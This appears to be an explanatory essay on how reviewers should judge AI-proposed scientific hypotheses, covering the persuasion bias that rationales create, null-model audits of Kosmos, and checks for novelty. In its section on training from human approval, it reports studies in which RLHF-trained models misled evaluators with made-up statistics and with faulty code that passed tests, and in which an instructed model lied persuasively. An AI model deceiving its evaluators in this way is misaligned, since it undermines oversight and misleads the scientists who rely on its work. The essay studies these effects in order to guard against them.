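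Robin's hypothesis is a chain like Swanson's, in which ripasudil makes cells engulf more debris and engulfing more debris protects sight. The experiments supported the first step, but the drug could still fail to protect sight, for example if the cells' trouble engulfing debris is a result of the disease rather than a cause, or if too little of the drug reaches the back of the eye. Researchers would need to test ripasudil in people with the disease to find out.

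### Why a working drug may have the wrong explanation

A successful cell test also provides only weak support for the mechanism in a system's rationale, because a drug can work for some other reason. For example, a liver fibrosis drug that blocks a protein controlling gene activity can affect many genes at once, and many of the resulting changes in the cell could be responsible for reduced scarring. In a leukaemia test, a drug might block the protein that the rationale names but kill the cells by damaging something else they need.

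Suppose a system names the right mechanism for 20 of every 100 drugs it proposes. Drugs whose mechanism it names correctly pass the cell test 80% of the time, and the others pass 30% of the time. Then 16 drugs will pass for the stated reason and 24 for some other reason. Passing the test raises the probability that the stated mechanism is right from 20% to 40%, but the explanation is still probably wrong. These figures are invented, but the same thing will happen whenever correct explanations are uncommon and drugs often pass for other reasons.

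Someone who only wants a treatment may not mind at first if the proposed mechanism is wrong, but the mechanism matters when researchers use it to decide what to do next. They might design a more potent drug against the supposed target protein, or limit a trial to patients in whom that protein is overactive. If the original drug works in some other way, the new drug may do nothing and the trial may enrol the wrong patients.

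Sometimes a laboratory test directly measures what a hypothesis claims. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes tests of binders, proteins designed to stick to a chosen target, where the only claim was that the protein would stick. The designs worked for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of individual designs bound, depending on how the researchers set up the models, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, which reduces the opportunity for wishful interpretation.

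The two success rates measure different things, and the first depends heavily on how many designs the researchers tried. If each design has a 22% chance of binding and the outcomes are independent, testing 11 designs gives about a 93% chance that at least one will bind, which matches 14 targets out of 15. With a 12% chance per design, it would take 21 designs to reach the same chance. The share of individual designs that bound is therefore a better measure of the models' skill, although the typical projects may have had easier or harder targets. Even a protein that binds tightly may have no effect on a disease.

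### A correct hypothesis with published ingredients

Co-Scientist's third test was to explain a finding about DNA that moves between bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had found nearly identical pieces of this DNA in different species. The pieces make their own protein shell, as a virus does, but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. The finding was puzzling because a phage's tail usually lets it enter only certain bacteria.

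José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues had found by experiment, but not yet published, that certain pieces of DNA can enter many kinds of bacteria by using tails from many different phages. When the researchers asked Co-Scientist how the DNA does this, it returned five hypotheses and ranked the correct one first. Gottweis and colleagues describe this as an independent discovery that matched the unpublished experiments.

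How independently Co-Scientist reached the hypothesis depends on what it was given. The researchers' material included a 2023 paper from Penadés's group showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages. When that paper was published, the group thought the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell, including tails from phages that infect other species. Penadés has said that everything the system needed had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system put them together.

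That is still an achievement, and it is what Swanson meant by undiscovered public knowledge. The scientists had read the same papers and at first missed the answer. One possible reason is that they accepted the supposed limit on tails while the system ignored it. Ignoring a published limit happened to help here, but doing so would produce a spurious link whenever the limit was real.

The test also covered only one question, which the researchers chose because they knew the answer. In that respect it resembled replicating Swanson's fish oil discovery, but it had the important advantage that the answer was not yet in print. One correct answer doesn't show how often Co-Scientist would be right about questions that nobody has solved. Penadés said that the other four hypotheses all made sense, and his group began work on one that it had never considered. Without the experiments, an expert would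 have had five plausible explanations, and the system's ranking would have been the main reason to prefer the first.

There is a similar dispute over the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen expert said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Nobody has published evidence that settles the dispute. If Claude had learned about the enzymes from the Copenhagen team, finding them would be much weaker evidence that it can make further discoveries by itself.

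### From thousands of candidates to one announcement

The enzyme search is unusual because Anthropic published figures for most of its stages. The AI agents were looking for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). In 21.5 hours without human input, they found about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside them, and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. The announced system came from a side path in the search, when an agent reading the DNA near an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern.

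One of the 19 reports led to an announcement, but the other 18 weren't necessarily wrong, because a report that nobody pursued may still be correct. The figures show how strict the selection was, but not how many of the 19 reports, or of the thousands of discarded families, described something real.

Anthropic's scientists then tested part of the idea. They found that cells copy the repeated DNA into distinct short RNAs. Other researchers had already published measurements for one phage, and a quarter of an hour into an infection, these short RNAs accounted for up to 8% of all the RNA it produced. A pattern that arose by chance would be unlikely to show such activity, so this is good evidence that the repeats do something. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. The comparison with CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing,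 therefore depends on how the DNA is arranged, not on any observed function.

Few other projects publish this much about what happened before the final result. Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but describes the process of going from hypothesis to experiment to better hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". The seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues chose to highlight show what Kosmos can do when it works well, but their check of 102 statements, including those that turned out to be wrong, is much more useful for estimating how often Kosmos works well.

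Suppose two laboratories each publish a paper about three AI-proposed drugs that worked in cells. The first tested four drugs and the second tested 60. If the cell test gives a false positive for 5% of ineffective drugs, the second laboratory would expect three apparent successes even if none of its drugs worked, while the first would expect only 0.2. A reader who sees just the three successes can't tell which laboratory's results are more likely to be chance, however carefully each ran its experiments. Zitnik suggests that AI systems should keep a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it, which would let readers count the failures too.

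Even a complete record of tests would leave out the ideas that reviewers rejected. Testing the accepted links is enough to measure the positive predictive value, but measuring the false acceptance rate also requires testing some of the rejected ideas. Si and colleagues came closest to doing this, because they assigned ideas to researchers at random, regardless of what the first reviewers thought of them.

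## How a convincing explanation changes a reviewer's judgement

Reviewers rarely see an AI-generated hypothesis without its rationale. The rationale can improve their judgement if it contains evidence they didn't know about or reasoning they can check, but it can also make the hypothesis more believable without adding evidence. Plausibility bias means giving a claim more credence than the evidence warrants because its explanation is coherent, fluent or familiar. Psychologists were studying how explanations produce this bias long before language models existed, and researchers have recently tested for it in people who read model-written text.

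### Why explaining a claim makes it more believable

Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) covers studies in which people became more confident that something was true after having to explain why it might be, or imagine that it was. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, mention one such experiment from 1977. People explained how a possible event in somebody's life could have come about and then considered the event more likely, although explaining it had given them no new information about the person.

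Koehler argues that people explain a hypothesis by temporarily assuming it is true and seeing how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes what information they look for and how they interpret the evidence, so they give other possibilities less consideration. On this view, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. Reading a rationale is probably such a task. To follow the argument that active DNA-damage genes prepare a cell for radiation, a reviewer has to imagine that they do. A correlation between those genes and the cell's response then looks expected, and the reviewer may not think to ask whether random genes would give the same result.

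Later research supports the basic finding. Tešić and Hahn write that studies have consistently found that explaining an event increases people's confidence in it. They add that features such as simplicity make some explanations more believable. Simple mechanisms are easier to follow, but biological mechanisms are often complicated.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

The extra confidence can persist even after people learn that the evidence was worthless. Anderson and colleagues gave Stanford undergraduates descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, along with each man's answers to a risk-taking test. Half the students read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and the other half that he preferred cautious ones.

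In the second of two experiments, the researchers then told two thirds of the students that both cases were fictitious. Half of these students had first written an explanation of why risk-taking, or caution, makes a good firefighter. Finally, all the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on some new questions. The table shows how many percentage points more often they expected good firefighters to do so:

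| Group | Read that the risk-taker succeeded | Read that the cautious man succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were fictitious | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The fictitious cases continued to influence the students. Among those who had written an explanation, 84% of the gap remained, compared with 45% among those who had not. The gap would have fallen to about zero if the influence had ended.

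The students seemed to understand and accept the correction, but they still felt that the relationship they had seen was the true one, whatever the status of the two cases. Students in the other group already believed the opposite, yet one student who had read about the successful risk-taker warned the researchers that the experiment would fail because nobody would believe it.

Each group contained only ten students, so the percentages are rough. Anderson and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to keep a belief after losing the evidence for it, for instance if the exercise reminded someone of a real mechanism. But the two halves of the class held opposite beliefs about the same question, so they can't both have been right.

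A reviewer could likewise keep believing a hypothesis after a paper cited in its rationale is retracted, or a cited analysis turns out to contain a coding error, because the mechanism still seems to make sense. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a scientist who explains why early humans might have lived in a certain region, and still believes they did after the fossil evidence is discredited.

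### Technical detail and plausible mechanisms

Irrelevant technical detail can make a weak explanation more satisfying. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a sound explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Some explanations also included irrelevant information about brain activity. This information made the circular explanations more satisfying to people with no training in neuroscience and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Later experiments reproduced the effect in non-experts and found a similar preference in other sciences for explanations that mention a more fundamental science, such as biological explanations that mention chemistry.

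AI-generated rationales are full of this kind of detail. A rationale for a new use of a drug might name four proteins and two signalling pathways, although only one of the proteins affects whether the drug would work.

A plausible mechanism can also change how much weight people give to data. Jonathan Fugelsang and Valerie Thompson asked people to judge possible causes of an effect and gave them data on how often each cause and the effect occurred together. Strong data raised ratings more when the cause had a believable way of producing the effect.

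This isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose some data are four times as likely to appear if a link is true as if it is spurious. The data then multiply the odds that the link is true by four, which raises a probability of 1% to about 4%, but a probability of 30% to about 63%.

However, this reasoning only works if the reviewer had grounds for the 30% before seeing the data. An AI research system may find a correlation first and then write a mechanism to fit it. A reviewer who then raises their estimate of the link's probability once for the mechanism and again for the correlation has counted the same correlation twice.

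### How explanations from language models affect judgement

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what happens when a language model explains its answers. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight responses, four of them wrong, from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses in advance using real AI systems. Some responses gave only an answer, and others added an explanation, links to sources or both.

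The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with the wrong answers so often because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages. Without sources, an explanation increased agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by almost five when it was wrong.

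Participants also couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated justifications for correct answers 5.52 on average and justifications for wrong answers 5.51. Explanations made them less curious, too. They wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when Theta gave only a wrong answer, but 28% of the time when it explained the wrong answer.

Whether people benefit from agreeing more readily depends on how often the AI is right. Half of Theta's answers were right, and explanations slightly raised participants' own accuracy, from 44.5% to 47.7%. If only 5% of Theta's answers had been right and participants had agreed at the same rates, explanations would have lowered their accuracy from about 24% to 20%. An AI system's list of new hypotheses may well be closer to the 5% case.

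An explanation does not have to be especially persuasive to have this effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people recruited online. They predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. Three quarters also saw the model's explanation, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

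Participants who saw the neutral explanations followed the model's predictions significantly more often than those who saw only the predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. A reviewer who distrusts only exaggerated language would therefore have missed the most influential style.

Following the model more often did not make people more accurate, even though the model was right about 70% of the time. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason in an exploratory analysis and found that explanations increased agreement with the model's wrong predictions at least as much as with its right ones. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

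### When people can argue with the model

Reviewers can often question an AI system about its hypothesis instead of just reading the rationale. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from such conversations to distrust a bad adviser. In the third of their four experiments, undergraduates answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Some then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer.

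In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers chose a question for this round that the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about (95% confident on average). Some students learned the right answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer for the assistant's false one:

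| | Assistant right in the first four rounds | Assistant wrong in the first four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Feedback after each round | 67% | 21% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students became much more sceptical of an assistant that had been wrong. But students who had seen the assistant proved right four times gave up a correct answer two thirds of the time.

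Reviewers who assess hypotheses usually get feedback months later or not at all, so they have little chance to discover that a system is unreliable. Any quick feedback may concern simpler matters, such as whether the system summarized a paper correctly. Reviewers could come to trust a system on that basis even if it is much less reliable when it proposes new connections. Kosmos, for example, was less accurate when it combined literature with data than when it reported either one alone.

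The assistant's arguments had a large effect. Students who were told only which answer the assistant considered correct, with no reasons, adopted the false answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation with it.

Recognizing that an adviser is unreliable may not stop people from following its advice either. In the first experiment, students learned that the assistant had been wrong in all four earlier rounds, then discussed a final question they were unsure about. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet adopted its answer 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure to begin with.

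These results probably overstate the danger from an ordinary AI research system. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. It made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer. The students also had no financial reason to be accurate.

### Training models on human approval

Language models might also learn to be convincing from how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict their judgements. Developers then adjust the first model so that the second model scores its outputs highly. If people tend to approve of convincing errors, this process could reward those errors.

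Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

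The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their errors harder to spot. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a second version, which used a different source of human ratings for training, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, although the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

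Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. In one, the model started out defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and included invented evidence that people found convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Some faulty programs from the trained programming model passed every test the evaluators wrote.

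Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on how much of this would happen in normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that scored the answers during training was given no passage, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

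Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one version of the reading task with the full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was scoring higher by becoming more misleading. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall during training as it had in the original set-up. The newer model or the instructions may therefore explain part of the difference.

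They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. The original evaluations still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. It is uncertain how often ordinary training produces such models.

Someone who rates an untested hypothesis doesn't know whether it is true, just as the scoring model in the flawed set-up had no passage to check. If developers trained a system on such ratings, they would reward hypotheses for sounding right. They would need experimental results to reward true ones.

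### Whether the effects carry over to scientists

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public, and they spent minutes on each judgement. Scientists vetting a hypothesis in their own field know far more, can take longer, and may waste months of work if they are wrong. Irrelevant neuroscience did not mislead the experts in Weisberg's study, which suggests that knowledge of the field can protect scientists.

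However, some knowledge of a subject may not be enough to resist a persuasive assistant. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who rated their expertise in a subject higher were more accurate at first but no better at resisting the assistant. Only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", so this result is weak evidence about professional scientists. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

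The TxGNN pilot tested medical experts, but it can't show whether the system's chains of reasoning helped them reject false links or only made them more likely to agree with the system.

Experts may also lose some of their advantage when they judge new hypotheses. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people were easier to persuade when they were less sure of their own answer. Without feedback, students adopted the assistant's answer 89% of the time on the questions they were least sure about, compared with 44% on those they were surest about. A scientist may be quite certain about the established biology in a rationale but much less certain about the new link it proposes. Experts in the SciPredict study considered only a minority of experimental outcomes highly predictable.

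Convincing rationales therefore probably make scientists more willing to accept false links, at least in areas where they have no firm opinion. The size of the effect is unknown, and it could be much smaller than in students.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation can help reviewers reject a false claim if it makes an error easier to find. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, so a participant could work out that the share is about half without having to look up either figure.

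Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. Participants agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent, so they often missed or disregarded an error they could have found in seconds. The comparison with consistent explanations is less secure than the others because the contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions.

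Adding links to sources also helped, reducing agreement from 78.2% to 68.2% when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation. Participants opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases when links were available. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

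A useful rationale for a scientific hypothesis might state the number of samples, the number of comparisons, or the dose at which a drug had its effect. A reviewer can check these details and may find that one of them rules out the claim. The reviewer has much less to check if the rationale states that a result is "consistent with the known role" of a protein.

True claims can also be easier to defend than false ones. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the assistant's record could not have affected the result. When students were 90% sure of their initial answer, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more likely to change their mind if it was arguing for the truth. When they were 50% sure, the difference was only about one point. Without a conversation, correct recommendations were no more persuasive than incorrect ones, which suggests that people benefited from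 hearing the arguments and being able to question them.

The assistants conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which they had to defend something false, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. About half of these concessions concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The assistant had to argue that the starter would reach half its day-ten size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine. Reviewers may not be able to rely on such concessions from newer models. In the fourth experiment, the researchers used GPT-5 and removed the questions that had led to the most concessions, and the model did not concede in any of its 702 conversations.

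A modest persuasive advantage for true claims also does little to filter out false ones when true claims are rare. In the final round of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 63% when it argued for a false one. At those rates, if only 5% of claims were true, about 6% of the accepted claims would be true.

### Judging the claim before its rationale

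A reviewer can limit the influence of a rationale by judging the claim before reading the rationale. The claim should be a single sentence that states what is connected with what, in which direction and in whom, such as "Drug X slows the loss of neurons in people with Parkinson's disease." It should leave out the mechanism, the citations and the system's own score or ranking. The reviewer writes down the probability that the claim is true and at least one reason it might be false. Koehler's account suggests that this reason will be harder to think of after reading an argument for the claim.

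The reviewer then reads the rationale, records a second probability and notes which statement in the rationale caused any change. If the probability rises from 5% to 30%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:7, a factor of about eight. The reviewer has in effect judged that such a rationale is about eight times as likely to accompany a true link as a spurious one.

That may be justified if the rationale cites a large genetic study that the reviewer didn't know about. It is much harder to justify if the rationale only gives a sensible mechanism, since people can find one even for a random list of genes. In the earlier fruit fly example, a sensible category multiplied the odds by only about 1.2, which would raise a probability of 5% to about 6%.

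This procedure takes little effort, but nobody appears to have tested it on scientists who vet AI hypotheses. It can't remove all plausibility bias, because the claim itself may sound familiar or resemble the reviewer's own ideas. Some reviewers may also stick too closely to their first estimate and give a good argument too little weight. Reviewers should therefore treat the first estimate as a record of their initial view and be willing to change their minds.

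The record also helps if a cited study later turns out to be wrong, because the reviewer can go back to the first probability and reconsider the claim without that study. The students in Anderson and colleagues' study had no such record, and most of those who had written an explanation seem to have kept much of their belief even though they knew it rested on fictitious cases.

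## How to check a single proposed connection

Once a reviewer has written down a first estimate and read the rationale, the link itself can be checked. The steps below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive, so that a link with an obvious fault fails before anyone pays for an experiment:

1. Restate the link with its direction, size and population.
2. Open the source for each step of the rationale.
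3. Search for contrary findings and earlier publication.
4. List rival explanations.
5. Compare the result with a null model.
6. Test the link on fresh data.

No study appears to have tested the whole sequence on AI hypotheses, but several have tested parts of it.

### Restating the link

Kosmos proposed that the activity of a cell line's DNA-damage genes before irradiation predicts its p53 response. As worded, the claim fits a positive or negative correlation of any size, in any kind of cell. Evidence could more easily contradict a specific version: "Human cell lines with higher average activity of these five DNA-damage genes before irradiation show a larger rise in the activity of nine p53 target genes six hours afterwards, with a correlation of at least 0.5."

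Choosing a direction beforehand matters because people can explain a correlation in either direction. Damage signals help to activate p53, which suggests a positive correlation. But cells that repair damage well might have less damage left to activate p53, which suggests a negative one. Nusrat and Nusrat found a negative correlation. If it had been stronger, a reviewer who had not chosen a direction could have counted it as support.

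The size of an effect matters because a large enough study makes even trivial effects statistically significant. In 10,000 patients, a correlation of 0.02 has a p-value just under 0.05, although it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation. The population studied also matters because a finding may not apply outside it. Kosmos's four cell lines came from normal skin, a melanoma, a liver tumour and blood, so they provide little evidence about how, for example, breast tumours respond to radiation.

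### Opening the sources

The reviewer should next split the rationale into single claims and open the source for each. The source should report an effect in the same direction as the claim, under conditions that match the proposed link, such as species, tissue and dose. The claim that joins the others usually has no source. The reviewer should mark it as an inference, since it is often the only new part of the hypothesis.

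Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, automated this step with a detector called KnowHD and used a benchmark called TruthHypo to measure how much it helps. The benchmark contains 2,024 pairs, each matching a gene with a chemical, a disease or another gene. For two thirds of the pairs, more than one paper from 2024 or later reported a relationship that was missing from a database of earlier findings. The other pairs have no recorded relationship. Language models trained on earlier knowledge had to propose how each pair is related, if at all.

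GPT-4o with access to both the database and older papers did best, giving the right answer 67% of the time. It recognized 89% of the real relationships, and 87% of the pairs it called related really were. These figures imply that it also proposed a relationship for about 28% of the unrelated pairs. The 87% is high mainly because two thirds of the pairs were related. If only 5% had been related and the error rates were the same, only about 15% of its proposed relationships would be real.

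When GPT-4o was given the older papers but not the database, it recognized only 64% of the real relationships, though it proposed one for just 13% of the unrelated pairs. At a base rate of 5%, that would raise the share of proposed relationships that are real to about 20%. These estimates are rough, because some pairs without a recorded relationship may have one that nobody has found.

KnowHD splits a model's rationale into separate claims and searches older papers, the database or both for evidence on each. A language model then judges whether the evidence supports each claim, and the share of supported claims is the hypothesis's groundedness score. For pairs of a chemical and a gene, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini was right 61% of the time overall and 73% of the time when the groundedness score was above 80%, so more than a quarter of the well-supported hypotheses were still wrong.

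Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write five hypotheses for each pair and kept the one with the highest score. When the model had both kinds of source, this raised its accuracy from about 60% to 63%. When it had to rely on what it had learned in training, taking the majority answer worked better than using the scores.

They then tried the detector on free-form hypotheses. Two experts compared 54 pairs with very different scores, and 59% of the time they judged the better-grounded hypothesis more likely to be true. This is a small preference, and nobody tested which hypotheses were true.

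A missing source doesn't show that a claim is false. When GPT-4o-mini wrote rationales for chemical–gene pairs with help from a database, the papers alone supported 51% of its claims, and the papers and database together supported 73%. A reviewer who can't find support should record the claim as "not found" and ask someone who knows the field before rejecting it.

### Contrary findings and earlier publication

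KnowHD scores a claim 1 if the evidence supports it and 0 otherwise, so a claim that a study has contradicted gets the same score as one that nobody has studied. A reviewer needs to tell these apart by searching separately for evidence against the link. For a proposed drug, that search might cover trials that found no benefit, reports of harm, and registered trials whose results were never published.

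Finding no contrary evidence is only weak evidence for the link, because failed experiments often go unpublished. Suppose a link has a 20% chance of being true, and a search would have a 30% chance of finding contrary evidence if the link were false and no chance if it were true. Finding none would then raise the link's probability only to about 26%.

The search for earlier publication needs just as much effort. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) found this in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, where 13 experts assumed that each of 50 AI-written research documents copied earlier work and tried to find the original. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of the system in Si and colleagues' 2024 study. The other 14 were examples that the developers of that system and of The AI Scientist had chosen to publish.

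They judged that 18 of the 50 documents (36%) either matched one or two earlier papers point by point or took a large part of their method from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the cases (24% of the 50 documents). None of the documents credited its sources.

One confirmed case, published as an example in the 2024 study, was a method for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Each part of the method matched a part of a 2023 paper but had a different name. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar the model's answers are to one another, became a "resonance graph". The 2024 study's expert reviewers had not noticed the match, but they had been asked to rate the idea's novelty and feasibility, not to search for an earlier source.

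Automated checks also have trouble finding the original paper. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals, then tested whether software could detect the copying. When given the original, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognized about 89% of the copies. When they had to find it through an academic search engine, they detected 69% and 51%, respectively. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and the literature search system OpenScholar detected none of the 36 copies they were tested on.

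A reviewer should search for the proposed link using ordinary technical terms instead of the AI system's own vocabulary. The search should also cover full texts and patents, as Kostoff's criticism of LitLinker showed.

The study has no comparison group of human proposals, so it doesn't show that AI systems reuse earlier work more often than people do. The experts were also told to expect copying, which may have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the people who wrote the supposed source lowered the similarity score by at least two points on the five-point scale, although the confirmed figure of 24% includes these corrections.

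Finding an earlier publication may even save the cost of an experiment, because the paper may report how the idea performed.

### Rival explanations

Before looking at any statistics, the reviewer should write down what else could produce the same pattern. The list can start with the sources of spurious links described earlier, which are chance, a shared cause, a generic signal and a faulty inference. It should also include the possibility that the effect runs in the opposite direction. A rival explanation is most useful if it predicts a result that the proposed link does not.

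The table gives one rival for each of three links that Kosmos proposed in radiation biology. According to Kosmos, the activity of the gene CDO1 before irradiation predicts how strongly a group of other genes in breast cancer cells responds to radiation.

| Proposed link | Rival explanation | Result that would favour the rival |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-damage genes predict the p53 response | The cell lines come from different tissues | No correlation among lines from the same tissue |
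| CDO1 predicts the response of a group of genes | Both depend on the subtype of breast cancer | No correlation within a subtype |
| A twelve-gene score predicts relapse in prostate cancer | The score reflects how fast the tumour's cells divide | No predictive power after adjusting for cell division |

The rival explanation for CDO1 is serious because the genes in question respond most strongly in "basal-like" cell lines, which resemble one subtype of breast cancer. If CDO1 is also more active in those lines, the correlation could appear even if it has nothing to do with radiation.

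Adjusting for a rival explanation can also hide a real effect. If the twelve genes cause relapse by making cells divide faster, adjusting for cell division will remove their predictive power. The reviewer therefore needs to decide whether the rival explanation is an alternative to the proposed mechanism or part of it.

### Comparing the result with a null model

To build a null model, the reviewer has to choose what to randomize. Shuffling the patients' outcomes tests whether a gene score is related to the outcome at all. Replacing the genes with random ones tests whether the original genes predict the outcome better than random genes do. In the breast cancer data discussed earlier, a signature could easily pass the first test and fail the second, because so many genes predicted survival.

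Nusrat and Nusrat audited Kosmos by reconstructing three of its hypotheses from public data, measuring each proposed effect, and then repeating the measurement thousands of times with random genes in place of the ones in the hypothesis.

For the p53 hypothesis, they averaged the starting activity of the five DNA-damage genes in each cell line and compared that average with the average rise in the nine p53 targets. They then repeated the comparison with 10,000 random sets of five genes.

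The second hypothesis concerned 16 breast cancer cell lines, measured with and without radiation. Nusrat and Nusrat took the 250 genes whose response varied most between lines and sorted them into three groups, including one in which radiation reduced activity most and one in which it increased activity most. Kosmos had proposed that the gene OGT predicts how strong the reduction is and that the gene CDO1 predicts how strong the increase is. The audit compared OGT and CDO1 each with 10,000 random genes.

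They tested the third hypothesis, the twelve-gene score for prostate cancer, on 248 patients and compared it with 5,000 random twelve-gene scores. They measured performance with the concordance index and the hazard ratio. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapses first, so guessing gives 0.5. The hazard ratio is the factor by which the relapse rate changes for each one-unit rise in the score.

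| Kosmos's claim | Sample | Result | Random alternatives at least as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-damage genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts the reduced activity | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts the increased activity | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| Twelve-gene score predicts relapse | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613 | 1.66% |
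| Same score, second measure | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Nusrat and Nusrat classified the p53 hypothesis as refuted, CDO1 as well-supported, and the twelve-gene score as uncertain. They concluded that OGT did not meet their threshold for significance.

"Refuted" is too strong for the p53 hypothesis. With only four cell lines, even a perfect match between the two rankings would have a p-value of 0.083, which misses a 5% threshold. The OGT result is also inconclusive, because with 16 lines the underlying correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.65.

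CDO1 did much better, and its p-value of 0.0039 would remain significant after correcting for the five comparisons in the table. But 0.39% of 10,000 random genes is about 39 genes. If Kosmos had searched all 10,000 for the best predictor, we would expect it to find a gene this good even if CDO1 had no special role.

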